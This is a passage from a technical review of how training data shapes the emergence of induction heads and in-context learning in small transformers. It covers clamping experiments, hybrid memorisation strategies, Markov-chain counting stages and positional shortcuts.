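The number of facts to memorise also affects whether a model first learns to recall facts from training or to use facts from its prompt. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained eight-layer language models on invented biographies of 50,000 people, with four facts about each. When each document gave a person's facts only once, the models learned to recall them but not to use facts from a prompt. When each document described its people twice in different words,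 the models learned to use the prompt first and to recall facts later.

The two-layer network learned in the opposite order, with memorisation first. Class count probably explains much of the difference, because 200,000 facts take far longer to memorise than eight pairs. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model copied the answers from the context, but the biography test doesn't establish that an induction head found them.

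Changing pairings and errors in the context affect learning differently. With $f_v$, memory is sometimes wrong but the context is always right, so changes favour copying. Kim and colleagues also tested errors in the context, by giving false values in a person's first description and leaving the later one correct. With 1% of values false, the models first learned to use the prompt and then largely lost the ability, ending at 31.5% accuracy on people they had never seen. With 10% false, they ended at 14.1%.

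Uneven frequencies preserved the ability when the people followed a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 1, with final accuracies of 84.0% and 57.4%. The models saw many of these people too rarely to memorise them well, so the context remained useful, much as rare tokens in the theorem maintain the push towards copying.

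## Experiments that fix parts of the circuit during training

According to the theories so far, the plateau occurs because some parts of the circuit can't learn much until other parts have learned. This is hard to test by watching an ordinary training run, because parts that depend on each other tend to improve abruptly at the same time. In 2024, Singh and colleagues instead supplied some parts ready-made from the first training step and observed how the network learned the rest.

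This method, called clamping, holds chosen activations, the numbers a network computes from its input, at ideal values throughout training while the remaining weights learn as usual. For example, one clamp makes a first-layer head always give all its attention to the preceding token. The idea comes from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control brain cells. Reddy similarly fixed the label preference at zero, but only in the reduced model.

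Each sequence showed two labelled characters and then a query from one of the same two classes. The data had 50 classes with one image each, and five labels. The team reassigned the labels at random in every sequence, so the network could solve the task only by copying labels from the sequence. The network was a two-layer, attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer, trained with Adam. Its accuracy plateaued at 50% and then rose to 99.99%, and it also handled unseen classes and unseen pairs of labels.

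### Three sub-circuits

The team divided the induction head's work into small steps and clamped different combinations of them, focusing on a single second-layer head. They concluded that three sub-circuits interact to cause the sudden drop:

| Sub-circuit | What it does | Closest strength |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Attends to the preceding token and writes it into the residual stream | $p$ |
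| Matching | Finds the query and the notes in the residual stream and compares them | $m$ |
| Copying | Reads the label at the matching position and turns it into a prediction | $r$ |

The clamps had these effects:

| Supplied from the start | Strengths left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $p$, $m$, $r$ | Plateau, then a sudden drop |
| Previous-token attention only | $m$, $r$ and the writing of notes | Much the same |
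| Whole first-layer sub-circuit | $m$, $r$ | Plateau, then a drop that took about 38% as long |
| Copying | $p$, $m$ | Short plateau, then a drop that took about 25% as long |
| First layer and copying | $m$ | Close to a smooth exponential fall |
| First layer and matching | $r$ | Smooth exponential fall |

The nested-logit formula, in which $r$ has to grow before $m$ and $m$ before $p$, accounts for most of this pattern. If $p$ is supplied, $m$ still has to wait for $r$. If $r$ is supplied, $m$ can start at once and only $p$ has to wait, so the plateau is short. When only $m$ or only $r$ is left to learn, it has a slope immediately. With two pairs and five labels, supplying perfect matching also raises the initial slope for $r$ from 0.12 to 0.8. (These comparisons are not in the paper.)

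The formula fits less well when only previous-token attention is supplied. In the formula, that attention is the whole first-layer step, yet supplying it barely changed the loss curve. A real network also has to learn to write information about the previous token where the second layer can read it, and the formula leaves this out. Clamping the whole first layer also kept that information separate from the original tokens, which made it easier to read and may explain some of the speed-up.

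The second layer has to learn where to read the first layer's output, which also explains why the team clamped activations rather than weights. When they gave a new network the first layer of a trained one, the second layer learned much faster if both networks had started from the same random weights. A trained first layer writes its output in directions that depend on its starting weights, so a second layer from a different start has to learn those directions.

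Clamping can also give different results from measurements taken during ordinary training. Copying still seemed to appear in a jump when the team supplied perfect matching to snapshots of a normal run, but the network learned copying smoothly when they supplied perfect matching throughout training. The jump in the snapshots therefore comes from copying's dependence on the other parts.

The team's simple model, which has to match a product of three vectors, behaves the same way. Fixing one vector at its correct value shortens the plateau, and fixing two removes it. Near the starting point, a small step of size $\epsilon$ in all three vectors can lower the loss only in proportion to $\epsilon^3$. With two vectors left to learn, the reduction is proportional to $\epsilon^2$, which is much larger when $\epsilon$ is small. However, none of the transformer clamps left only the first layer to learn,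 so the experiments don't show directly that this layer would learn smoothly on its own.

Guiding a model's attention also removed plateaus in a task without copying. In Baherwani and colleagues' odd-or-even task, one model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but learned the task in under 1,000 when the researchers biased its attention towards the relevant bits.

Clamping a second-layer head to attend only to the wrong label led to a different circuit. The network still learned smoothly, but by elimination, copying both labels and then subtracting the wrong one. Networks without clamps sometimes learned this solution when there were only two possible labels. In the nested-logit formula, it corresponds to negative $m$ and $r$, the direction that competes with the induction head when every context contains every label. The disadvantage of elimination is also smaller with two pairs, because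 the correct label's lead can reach $|r|/4$, compared with $|r|/16$ for eight pairs.

### Several induction heads that add up

All eight second-layer heads became induction heads to some degree. The strongest reached 98% accuracy with the other seven deleted. Deleting just that head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the other seven together could do nearly as well. Deleting any other single head had almost no visible effect, even though one of them scored 75% alone. Deleting heads one at a time can therefore make useful heads look irrelevant.

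The extra heads were not necessary, but they made learning faster. With any single second-layer head active throughout training, the network still became nearly perfect, but its loss dropped later. With the strongest head and any one other active, the loss curve was close to the full network's. Theories with one head per layer leave out this effect, so in a larger network they can describe the order of learning better than its speed.

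The first layer had three previous-token heads, and the second-layer heads used overlapping combinations of them. The other five first-layer heads mainly helped with copying. Accuracy fell to 34% when the team removed these five heads' contribution to what the second layer copied but kept the second layer's attention unchanged. This may be why clamping all eight first-layer heads to the preceding token severely slowed learning, while clamping fewer made little difference.

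It is unclear whether the later induction heads form to correct the mistakes of the strongest one. On the 1,553 training sequences that the strongest head got wrong on its own, the other heads also tended to do worse than usual. But with perfect attention, two of them almost never failed on the two labels that the strongest head copied least reliably.

### Classes slow matching and labels slow copying

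Increasing the number of classes or labels delayed the sudden drop in loss. Clamping showed that adding classes slowed matching but not copying, while adding labels greatly slowed copying but not matching. Singh and colleagues suggest that more classes require more precise comparisons and more labels require more precise copying. With some starting weights, however, the network learned 15 labels as quickly as 10.

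More classes slowed matching in this task, where labels changed in every sequence, so there was nothing to memorise. When labels are fixed, more classes also slow memorisation, and copying benefits if memorisation slows more than matching does. This may explain the earlier finding that a large class count favours copying. Nguyen and Reddy don't account for the slower matching, because in their formula the time needed to learn copying doesn't depend on class count.

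The team suggests that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models, because copying would take longer to learn. They did not test this.

### The hybrid strategy that replaces copying

Singh and colleagues (2025) used clamping to investigate why ICL can appear and then fade while the training loss keeps falling. They trained a similar two-layer network on 12,800 classes with 20 images each, and every class kept the same label throughout training. Each context again had two pairs, and one always came from the query's class, so the network could solve the task by either copying or memorising.

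Four tests distinguished the strategies:

| Test | What the context contains | Copying | Hybrid strategy | Pure memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | The query's class, with labels replaced by 0 and 1 | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| IWL | Neither the query's class nor its label | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Hybrid | The query's usual label, but next to another class | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
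| Swapped labels | Both classes, with their usual labels exchanged | Gives the new label | Gives the usual label | Gives the usual label |

The network relied mainly on copying early in training. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it could use both copying and the hybrid strategy, but its answers on the swapped-label test shifted from the new labels to the usual ones. By the end of training, it scored 98.7% on the hybrid test when the team compared only the two labels in the context.

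The network barely learned to answer from pure memory. In a much longer run, accuracy on the IWL test reached 0.08%, compared with 0.008% for guessing among all 12,800 labels. Training never required this ability, because the correct label was always in the context and the network only had to remember which of two labels usually went with the query. An IWL test alone would therefore not have shown what the network had memorised.

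### How the two strategies share a circuit

In the hybrid strategy, the second-layer heads attend to the label paired with the query's class in training, wherever it appears in the context, and copy it. They also copy the label they attend to when the network uses ICL, but the first layer's attention changes. Its heads attend to the preceding token during ICL, and later each label position attends mainly to itself.

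The team proposes that the first layer gradually learns to turn each label into something like a typical image of its class. The second layer could then keep comparing the query with an image-like representation at each label. During ICL, that representation describes the image just before the label, while in the hybrid strategy it describes the image that usually goes with the label. On this account, $p$ declines while the mechanisms behind $m$ and $r$ stay in place. The team couldn't directly check what the representations contained.

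They could test whether the second layer stayed the same by combining layers from different times in training:

- **Final second layer, earlier first layer.** After the initial flat stretch, these networks showed nearly the same rise and fall of ICL as the original.
- **First layer fixed, later second layer.** Behaviour stayed almost exactly as it was when the first layer had been saved.

The change from copying to the hybrid strategy therefore happens almost entirely in the first layer. The second layer still depends on the first at the end of training. Removing the first layer's contribution to the keys that the second layer uses for matching reduced accuracy on the hybrid test from 98.7% to 57.5%. The hybrid strategy doesn't require this dependence, because a one-layer network learned the strategy equally well.

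In the language models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, heads changed roles only from induction to encoding a whole task. Their measurements don't show that performing induction first helped the heads encode tasks later.

### How learning the hybrid speeds up copying

The network learned ICL quickly when the labels were fixed, but it got stuck on a long plateau when the team randomised the labels in every sequence so that only ICL could work. This suggests that memorised pairings also help the network learn to copy, even if they compete with copying.

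Next they supplied the second layer and output weights from the end of a normal run. The network had switched to the hybrid strategy by then, but a new first layer trained with these weights quickly learned ICL. Since the normal run had used ICL earlier, its second layer might have kept something it learned during that period. To rule this out, the team trained another network on data that the hybrid strategy could solve but ICL could not. New networks could still learn ICL with second layers saved from this network after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences. Layers saved earlier had not learned enough, and those saved later had probably become too specialised.

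The experiment supplied matching and copying weights together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. Copying may account for much of the benefit, because the 2024 clamping experiments showed that copying is slow to learn when there are many labels, and this experiment had 12,800. Fixed pairings would then help by giving the network an easier way to start learning to read out labels. A similar effect might explain why Tong and Pehlevan's networks did better than guessing when the classes were fixed but not when they were always new. Shared attention heads can't be the reason, though, because some of those networks had no attention heads.

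Once the hybrid was fully formed, it prevented ICL. Networks that the team switched from the hybrid-only data to the normal data early in training developed ICL for a while, but those switched later did not. ICL therefore appears only if the hybrid develops slowly enough. But when the team prevented ICL by blocking previous-token attention, the hybrid still formed on nearly the same schedule.

They also tested whether the starting weights happened to contain most of an induction head already. In a new run with the same starting weights, they disabled the three first-layer heads that ICL had relied on in the original run. ICL still appeared, slightly later, using other heads.

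### A minimal model of competition and cooperation

The team call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". Their minimal model extends the earlier product of three vectors to four:

$$\mathcal{L}=\left(E_{\text{copy}}+\kappa\right)E_{\text{hybrid}}+\alpha\,\lVert \mathbf a\otimes \mathbf d\rVert^2,$$

$$E_{\text{copy}}=\lVert T_{\text{copy}}-\mathbf a\otimes \mathbf b\otimes \mathbf c\rVert^2,\qquad E_{\text{hybrid}}=\lVert T_{\text{hybrid}}-\mathbf d\otimes \mathbf b\otimes \mathbf c\rVert^2 .$$

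The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of another, and $T_{\text{copy}}$ and $T_{\text{hybrid}}$ are the correct products. The vectors $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$ represent the shared second layer. The vectors $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf d$ represent the first layer's two possible roles, in which each token attends to the preceding token ($\mathbf a$) or to itself ($\mathbf d$). The last term penalises the first layer for having both roles at once.

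Because the two errors are multiplied, each strategy learns more slowly as the other's error falls. When copying is perfect, the hybrid's gradient from the main part of the loss shrinks to $\kappa$ times its error gradient. If $\kappa>0$, the hybrid keeps learning, since only a perfect hybrid can bring the loss to zero. The penalty then drives $\mathbf a$ to zero and copying disappears. If $\kappa=0$, either strategy can bring the loss to zero, and the model ends up using whichever learns faster.

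In simulations, $\mathbf a$, $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$ had 20 entries each, and $\mathbf d$ had 160 to make the hybrid slower to learn. With $\kappa=\alpha=0.1$, copying appeared first and later gave way to the hybrid. With $\kappa=0$, copying lasted. The team chose these settings so that copying would form first and the hybrid would replace it, so reproducing that order is weak evidence for the model. A more useful result was a small bump in the hybrid's error just as copying formed, which the team then also noticed in the real transformer's loss curve.

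### Why identical images make ICL last

The model suggests that ICL would last if it performed as well as the hybrid by the end of training. The hybrid matches a query to a fixed label, whereas ICL has to match it to another image of the same class, which may look different. The team removed this disadvantage by making the matching image in the context identical to the query. Each class still had 20 images across the data, so memorising was no easier than before. With this change, ICL appeared and lasted.

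ICL also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer transformer with MLPs, trained on contexts of eight pairs, when the matching images were identical. This comparison is less decisive because ICL had not fully disappeared in the ordinary run by the end of training.

Within-class variation can therefore help ICL early in training and hurt it later. It slows memorisation, which gives copying time to form, but it also makes matching less reliable and may eventually hurt copying. In the two-layer network, training on 1,600 classes produced only a weak, temporary ICL effect with 20 images per class and none with five. ICL is more likely to appear and persist when images vary widely across the data but match closely within each context.

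These results depend on the architecture. In two-layer networks trained on this task, ICL appeared with learned absolute position embeddings but not with two other common kinds. When the team added MLPs and used 12,800 classes with five images each, ICL faded and then returned.

### Can memorising and copying still count as independent rivals?

In the additive model of Nguyen and Reddy, memorising affects copying only by reducing the error left to learn from, so fixed labels can delay copying but never speed it up. Singh and colleagues observed a speed-up, which contradicts this prediction for their network. ICL fades in the additive model because of uneven weight decay, but in Singh and colleagues' minimal model because the hybrid reaches a lower loss.

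The theory of Muşat and colleagues has a similar limitation, because in it memory can only weaken the push towards copying. Their 28 directions include a way for the query to attend to its usual partner in the context, which would be a hybrid strategy. This didn't grow noticeably in their experiment, but most tokens there were rare, so memorised pairings could contribute little.

A modeller who treats the two as independent can reply that Nguyen and Reddy studied a different kind of network. It had an MLP that could memorise labels without using attention, while Singh and colleagues' main network had no MLPs. Each token in Nguyen and Reddy's network also contained both an item and its label, so there was no previous-token head to take on a new role. With two possible labels and 100 pairs in each context, both labels were almost always present, so checking which labels appeared would not have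 helped the network. When Singh and colleagues added MLPs and used fewer classes and images, they saw much more pure memorisation. The additive model's numerical predictions also matched the full one-layer network, whereas the four-vector model doesn't predict training times.

The later work by Gibson and colleagues supports a race between induction and memorising, even in a network where these strategies can share parts. Their induction head and the most developed memorising circuit both use previous-token attention in the first layer. In the second layer, the induction head matches symbols, while the memorising circuit averages over the sequence. Slowing the induction head or speeding up memorising still moved the lower class-count threshold in the direction expected from a race. However, the memorising strategy competing at this threshold is simpler and doesn't need previous-token attention.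 The result therefore shows that speed matters, but it doesn't rule out that sharing parts affects speed.

In the additive model, memorisation could also help copying form. Suppose learning memorised pairings first raises the readout strength $r$ from 0 to 1 but leaves the matching strength at zero. Solving Nguyen and Reddy's growth equations numerically from that starting point gives an emergence time about half as long. (This calculation is not in either paper.) Copying would then form sooner unless memorisation had already removed about half of its learning signal. Whether memorising helps or hinders copying would depend on how much of the readout they share and how quickly memorisation reduces the remaining error.

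## Training data that leads to simpler rules instead

Besides memorising pairings, a network can lower its loss on some training data with a rule that reads the context but is simpler than matching and copying. If the simpler rule leaves some loss, an induction head can still form, though perhaps later, as with sequences from random Markov chains. If the rule removes all the loss, as with trigger tokens at regular distances, the induction head may never form, and its absence can't be detected from the training loss.

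### From even guesses to pair counts

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer, attention-only transformers on sequences of 100 symbols, mostly with two or three possible symbols. Each sequence came from a new Markov chain with random transition probabilities, so the network had to estimate every probability from the sequence itself. The trigger task of Bietti and colleagues, by contrast, had global bigrams that the network could memorise.

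Suppose that the sequence so far is 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 0 1. During training, the network's prediction for the next symbol passes through three stages:

| Stage | Evidence used | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even guess | None | 0.50 |
| Symbol counts | Six of the ten symbols are 1 | 0.60 |
| Pair counts | A 1 followed only one of the five earlier 1s | 0.29 |

Symbol counts move the prediction in the wrong direction here, because they ignore the fact that this chain usually switches after a 1. The figure in the last row comes from the estimate

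$$\hat P(j\mid i)=\frac{c_{ij}+1}{c_i+V},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the number of times that $j$ has followed $i$, $c_i$ is the number of times that any symbol has followed $i$, and $V$ is the number of possible symbols. The added 1 and $V$ pull the estimate towards an even guess, which is right when there is little evidence and all transition probabilities were equally likely beforehand.

An induction head comes close to this estimate of 0.29. It attends equally to the five symbols that came directly after a 1 and averages them, which gives a probability of 0.20 that the next symbol is 1. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head, because it averages over all the matches instead of copying the symbol that followed one of them. In longer sequences, the gap between the two estimates would shrink.

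The team compared the network's predictions with each rule throughout training. The loss fell quickly to the level achieved by predicting from symbol counts, barely improved for a long time, then dropped sharply to nearly the lowest possible value. By then, the first layer attended to the preceding symbol and the second to symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. Training runs with ten random seeds went through the same stages, although the time of the drop varied. One-layer transformers never did better than symbol counts, even with eight times as much training.

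More complicated sequences add stages to learning. When each symbol depended on the previous two, a network with three heads per layer first guessed all symbols with equal probability, then predicted from counts of single symbols, then pairs, and finally triples. Networks with one head per layer got no further than pair counts.

### Why training pauses at each rule

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, attribute these pauses to regions where the loss is nearly flat. A $k$-gram rule finds earlier places where the preceding $k-1$ symbols match the most recent $k-1$, and counts which symbols came next. Symbol counts are the case $k=1$ and pair counts are the case $k=2$. In a simplified two-layer transformer, Varre et al. showed that the slope of the loss is almost zero at weights that implement a rule with a smaller $k$ than the data require.

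For example, suppose the current symbol is 1 and the next symbol depends on the last two. A 0 comes next 90% of the time if the symbol before the 1 was a 0, and 50% of the time if it was a 1. If both situations are equally common, the pair rule predicts a 0 with probability 0.7 in both, which is 0.2 too low in the first and 0.2 too high in the second. If a weight changes both predictions by the same amount, the two errors produce opposite gradients for it, which cancel.

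To leave the constructed solution, the network has to treat the two situations differently, which requires information about the symbol two places back. In that solution, the first-layer head that could fetch this symbol outputs nothing, and the second layer does not use that head's output, so changing only the head or only the second layer has no effect on the prediction. The previous-token strength $p$ and the matching strength $m$ depend on each other in the same way.

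The theorem bounds the size of the gradient at these settings:

$$\lVert\nabla\mathcal L\rVert = \sqrt c\;O\!\left(\mathbb E\,\lVert P_k-\hat P_k\rVert^2\right)+O\!\left(T\sqrt c\,e^{-c}\right).$$

Here $P_k$ is the true distribution of the next symbol given only the last $k-1$ symbols, $\hat P_k$ is its estimate from counting, $T$ is the sequence length and $c$ sets how sharply the heads attend. The first term comes from the error in estimating $P_k$ from a finite sequence, and the second from attention to the wrong positions. Both vanish as $T$ and $c$ grow together, which is why Varre and colleagues call the settings *near*-stationary.

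In an experiment with five symbols, sequences of length 32 and two first-layer heads, the loss plateaued where the theory suggests. Both heads first attended evenly to the whole sequence. At the next plateau, both attended to the preceding symbol, although one head would have been enough for the pair rule. One head then shifted its attention to the symbol two places back, and the loss dropped again.

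The theorem is about the shape of the loss, so it does not predict how long a pause lasts or guarantee that training will reach these points. The relevant slopes are also not exactly zero in finite sequences. Gibson and colleagues calculated them for a transformer that starts from symbol counts and learns pair counts:

$$\frac{dm}{dt}\approx\frac{I\,H_N}{3N},\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}\approx\frac{F}{3N},\qquad H_N=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N .$$

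$N$ is the number of symbols in the sequence, and $I$ and $F$ are positive constants that depend on the chains. The two small slopes are the ones from accidental correlations described in the section on the nested-logit formula. Both shrink as the sequence gets longer, which agrees with the theorem.

Since $H_N$ grows like $\ln N$, matching develops faster than previous-token attention, and the plateau's length is roughly proportional to $N/\ln N$ when the network predicts only the last symbol. Increasing the number of symbols from 256 to 1,024 makes the plateau about 3.3 times as long. The team confirmed this scaling in their reduced network and in a more standard transformer trained with stochastic gradient descent, but other optimisers and position encodings gave different results.

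The plateau grows much more slowly here than under the square law of Muşat and colleagues. Repetition probably explains the difference. With only ten possible symbols, a longer sequence contains proportionally more copies of the current symbol, so the burstiness $B$ rises with $N$. If the push on the circuit is proportional to $B$, this cancels one of the two factors of $N$. (This comparison is not in either paper.)

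### Does counting delay the induction head?

Edelman and colleagues varied the Markov chains to test whether an earlier stage helps the induction head form, hinders it or makes no difference. With two symbols, let $a$ be the probability that a 0 follows a 0, and $b$ the probability that a 1 follows a 1. If $a=b$, both symbols are equally common in the long run, so predicting from symbol counts is no better than an even guess. If $b=1-a$, the next symbol doesn't depend on the current one, so predicting from symbol counts is the best possible rule.

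The team trained transformers on a range of data sets between these extremes, with some random variation around each, and tested every transformer on ordinary random chains. Those trained on chains near $a=b$ learned pair counts much faster and had no long plateau. Removing the benefit of symbol counts during training therefore removed most of the delay, even though symbol counts still helped on the test data.

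The change also makes pair counts more useful, which weakens the conclusion. In long sequences from random two-symbol chains, using pair counts instead of symbol counts lowers the loss by about 0.08 nats on average. When $a=b$, with $a$ uniformly random, it lowers the loss by about 0.19 nats. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The larger reduction in loss from forming an induction head could account for some of the speed-up. Blocking symbol counts inside the network, without changing the data, would be a cleaner test.

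A minimal model gives a reason why counting might get in the way. It replaces the first layer with weights $v_d$ for looking $d$ places back, and the second layer with a table $W$ of scores between symbols. If the current symbol is $q$, the score for predicting symbol $i$ is

$$z_i=\sum_{t:\,x_t=i}\;\sum_{d\ge0}v_d\,W_{q,\,x_{t-d}} .$$

The model counts symbols if only $v_0$ is nonzero and all the entries of $W$ are equal. It counts pairs if only $v_1$ is nonzero and $W$ scores each symbol only against itself.

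Edelman and colleagues calculated the first gradient steps from a uniform start. On random chains, the first step moves $W$ in the right direction, since matching entries grow about four times as much as the others. It also pushes each weight $v_d$ in proportion to $(T-d)(T-d+1)/2$, which is largest at $d=0$ and so leads towards symbol counts. The previous-token weight $v_1$ becomes the largest only in the second step, after $W$ has begun to weight matches more heavily. If $a=b$, the leading term of the push towards symbol counts disappears.

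The calculation also predicts that the first layer attends three and five places back as well as one. Suppose again that $a=b$, and let $\lambda=2a-1$ measure how strongly a chain tends to repeat its symbol. The benefit of matching $d$ places back is proportional to the average of $\lambda^{d+1}$ over chains. For $a$ uniform between 0 and 1, this average is $1/3$ at $d=1$, zero at $d=2$ and $1/5$ at $d=3$. The team saw this alternating pattern in real transformers shortly before the loss dropped, which suggests that the minimal model captures part of how they learn. However, the minimal model spent little or no time predicting from symbol counts, so it doesn't reproduce the long plateau it is meant to explain.

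Reddy's experiments seem to show the opposite, since guessing among the context labels helped the induction head to form. The results probably differ because Reddy's network had no early slope for the readout strength $r$ without the benefit of this guessing. Chains with $a=b$ still provide one, because a chain that tends to repeat produces long runs, so even a rough average of the sequence gives some indication of the next symbol.

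In the analysis by Gibson and colleagues, counting also helps the induction head form. Previous-token attention initially strengthens mainly because of a path that feeds the first layer's average directly into the prediction. This path helps to count symbols, and the finished induction head doesn't use it, but without it the previous-token step would start more slowly. Counting may therefore start the circuit's formation while also reducing the loss that drives it, and the experiment with different chains measures only the net effect.

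### When the network can learn the chains themselves

If training reuses a fixed set of $K$ chains, the network can also memorise their transition probabilities. It then only has to work out which chain produced the sequence, which takes fewer symbols than estimating every probability from scratch. In the ten-symbol task of Gibson and colleagues, this gives four possible rules:

| Source of the prediction | Uses symbol counts | Uses pair counts |
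|---|---|---|
| The current sequence | Early stage for almost every $K$ | Statistical induction head |
| A memorised chain | First memorising stage | Later memorising stage |

With fewer than about 94 chains, the lower of the two thresholds in the section on class count, the network first relied on symbol counts, then used those counts to identify the chain, and gradually came to identify it by symbol pairs. Above that threshold, the time the induction head took to form no longer depended on $K$.

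In the later memorising stage, the second layer averages information about pairs into a single vector that identifies the chain. Replacing this vector with one from a sequence generated by another chain made the network predict according to that other chain.

A circuit of this kind can count pairs for chains it has never seen. A reduced model with no induction head did so when $K$ was large and the averaged vector had at least about 100 dimensions, one for each pair of symbols. The full transformer, with its second layer restricted to uniform attention, also learned pair counts when its vectors were about that long. Diverse data therefore make a network more likely to learn a general rule, but don't guarantee that an induction head will carry it out.

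Repetition within a sequence can also help a network skip an early memorising stage. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on three tasks, each of which assigned labels differently to the same 64 classes. Four item-label pairs in the context showed which task applied, and the query's class usually wasn't among them. Accuracy rose in three stages. The network first answered from the query alone, with 30–40% accuracy, then used the labels in the context to rule out some tasks, reaching about 75%. Finally, it joined each label to its item and reached 100%. When a quarter of the sequences included the query's class, raising $B$ in those sequences tended to remove the first stage. This agrees with earlier findings that burstiness favours using the context, but the final circuit was not an induction head. Its first layer joined items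 to labels in much the same way as an induction head's, while its second layer used the pairs to infer the task instead of looking for a match to copy.

### A shortcut based on position

Symbol counts leave some loss for an induction head to remove. Kawata and colleagues studied a shortcut that leaves none. In their task, a trigger token appears twice, and the network has to copy the token that followed it the first time. Each training sequence contains, in order:

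- $\ell$ random filler tokens
- the trigger and its output
- another $\ell$ filler tokens
- the trigger again, after which the network has to give the output.

The two stretches of filler are equally long, so the output is always halfway through the sequence. If the final trigger is at position $T=2\ell+3$, the output is at position $(T+1)/2$. A network can therefore learn which position to attend to for each possible $T$, without checking which token is the trigger. Both this shortcut and an induction head solve every training sequence, so distinguishing them requires test sequences with unequal stretches.

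Kawata and colleagues gave their one-layer transformer each token's predecessor, then took one large gradient step on the output matrix and one on the attention matrix. The attention matrix ends up with both links between positions and links between a trigger and the token after it.

The model learns whichever kind of link the training data strengthen more. Let $q_\ell$ be the share of training sequences with spacing $\ell$. Each such sequence contributes a signal roughly proportional to $1/\ell$, because evenly spread attention gives each token a smaller share in a longer sequence. A link between two positions gets a signal from only one spacing, so its strength is proportional to $q_\ell/\ell$. A trigger link gets a signal from all spacings, but only from sequences with that trigger. With $n$ possible triggers, its strength is proportional to the sum of $q_\ell/\ell$ over all spacings,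 divided by $n$.

The measure of diversity, which Kawata and colleagues call the max-sum ratio, compares the strongest single spacing with the sum:

$$R=\frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

It equals 1 when the spacing never changes and falls as the signal spreads over more spacings. The strongest position link is about $nR$ times as strong as a trigger link, ignoring constant factors.

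The theorem gives two thresholds for $R$, both of order $1/n$. If $R is below the lower threshold, the trained network copies correctly for every combination of spacings that fits into its maximum length, including unequal ones. If $R$ is above the upper threshold, the network fails on some of them. The theorem does not cover values between the two. Having more possible triggers makes the condition for correct copying harder to meet, because they divide the matching signal without weakening the position links.

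### Fixed and varied spacing

Kawata and colleagues compared a fixed spacing of 3 with spacings spread evenly from 3 to 8, using two possible triggers. For the varied data,

$$R=\frac{1/3}{1/3+1/4+1/5+1/6+1/7+1/8}\approx0.27 .$$

| | Always 3 | Evenly from 3 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity measure $R$ | 1 | 0.27 |
| Position link relative to trigger link ($nR$) | 2 | 0.55 |
| Strongest links in the trained network | From position 9 to position 5 | From each trigger to the token after it |

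Suppose a test sequence has one filler token before the first trigger and five after its output. The final trigger is still at position 9, but the output has moved from position 5 to position 3. The shortcut still copies the token at position 5, which is now a filler token. An induction head finds the token after the first trigger and gives the right answer.

With the fixed spacing, the network also had trigger links, but the position link was stronger. The network therefore relies more on the shortcut even though it is able to learn matching. Both solutions start to form in the same gradient step, and the data determine which is stronger.

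In a larger set of runs, the team varied the shortest and longest training spacings between 3 and 15. Accuracy on unequal spacings tended to rise as the longest spacing increased. The networks made two kinds of errors, both consistent with the theory. Some copied the token halfway through the sequence, and others copied from the position that is correct for the shortest training spacing, which usually receives the strongest signal.

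The team also trained a three-layer transformer with MLPs, using AdamW to update all its weights together. Varied spacing again favoured correct copying, but the change from one solution to the other was more gradual. This result is useful support for the theorem because the theorem relies on two very large gradient steps in a network that is given the previous token directly.

### The cost in context length

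Widening the range of spacings is an inefficient way to lower $R$ if the range starts with very short ones. With spacings spread evenly from 1 to $S$, the ratio is

$$R=\frac{1}{1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1S},$$

which falls only like $1/\ln S$. Suppose that there are 10 possible triggers and the network needs $R$ to be at most $1/10$. The range would then have to extend to more than 12,000 filler tokens. If the shortest spacing is 10 instead of 1, a range from 10 to 26 is enough.

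Longer spacings help because they give more nearly equal signals, so none of them dominates. But the cost of computing attention grows with the square of the sequence length. Kawata and colleagues worked out which mixture meets the condition $R\le1/n$ at the lowest average cost, and found that it uses only spacings from 1 to $n$, with frequencies proportional to their length:

$$q_\ell=\frac{2\ell}{n(n+1)},\qquad \ell=1,\dots,n .$$

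The longer spacings are more common, which exactly compensates for their weaker signals, so every position link is equally strong. For 10 triggers, the average of $\ell^2$ is 55, compared with 348 for an even spread from 10 to 26. In general the average is $n(n+1)/2$, so doubling the number of triggers means each training sequence takes about four times as much compute to process. This mixture minimises the compute per sequence, but the calculation doesn't account for the fact that a network might need more sequences to learn from it.

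Longer sequences therefore delay the induction head, because they weaken the signal for copying and lengthen the plateau. But they weaken the position links even more, which can make the network more likely to learn copying in the end.

This shortcut depends on absolute positions, and Kawata and colleagues leave relative positions for future work. A network given only how far back each token is can't easily locate the middle of the sequence. But with a fixed spacing of 3, the output is always four places before the final trigger, so attending four places back would work just as well. Varied spacing removes this alternative too, because no single distance is then right for every sequence.

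## Language-model pretraining: how much repetition is needed

Researchers decide what repeats and how often in the synthetic tasks, but ordinary text mixes several kinds of repetition: a first name that recurs with the same surname, a rare word that always splits into the same two tokens, and common words that recur with different words after them. Aoyama and colleagues measured how much repetition a language model needs to form an induction head and how long the head takes to appear. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch, first on web text and then on artificial text whose repetition they controlled.

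### Detecting the head and dating its appearance

They used the prefix-matching test of Olsson and colleagues, with a repeated string of $n=50$ random tokens. A head's score is its average attention, on the second pass, to the token it should copy:

$$\text{score}=\frac1n\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n}a_{i,\,i-n+1}.$$

Position $i-n$ holds the earlier copy of token $i$, so position $i-n+1$ holds the token to copy. A perfect induction head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014. The score depends on the previous-token strength $p$ and the matching strength $m$, but not on the readout strength $r$. The team reported the highest score among the model's heads.

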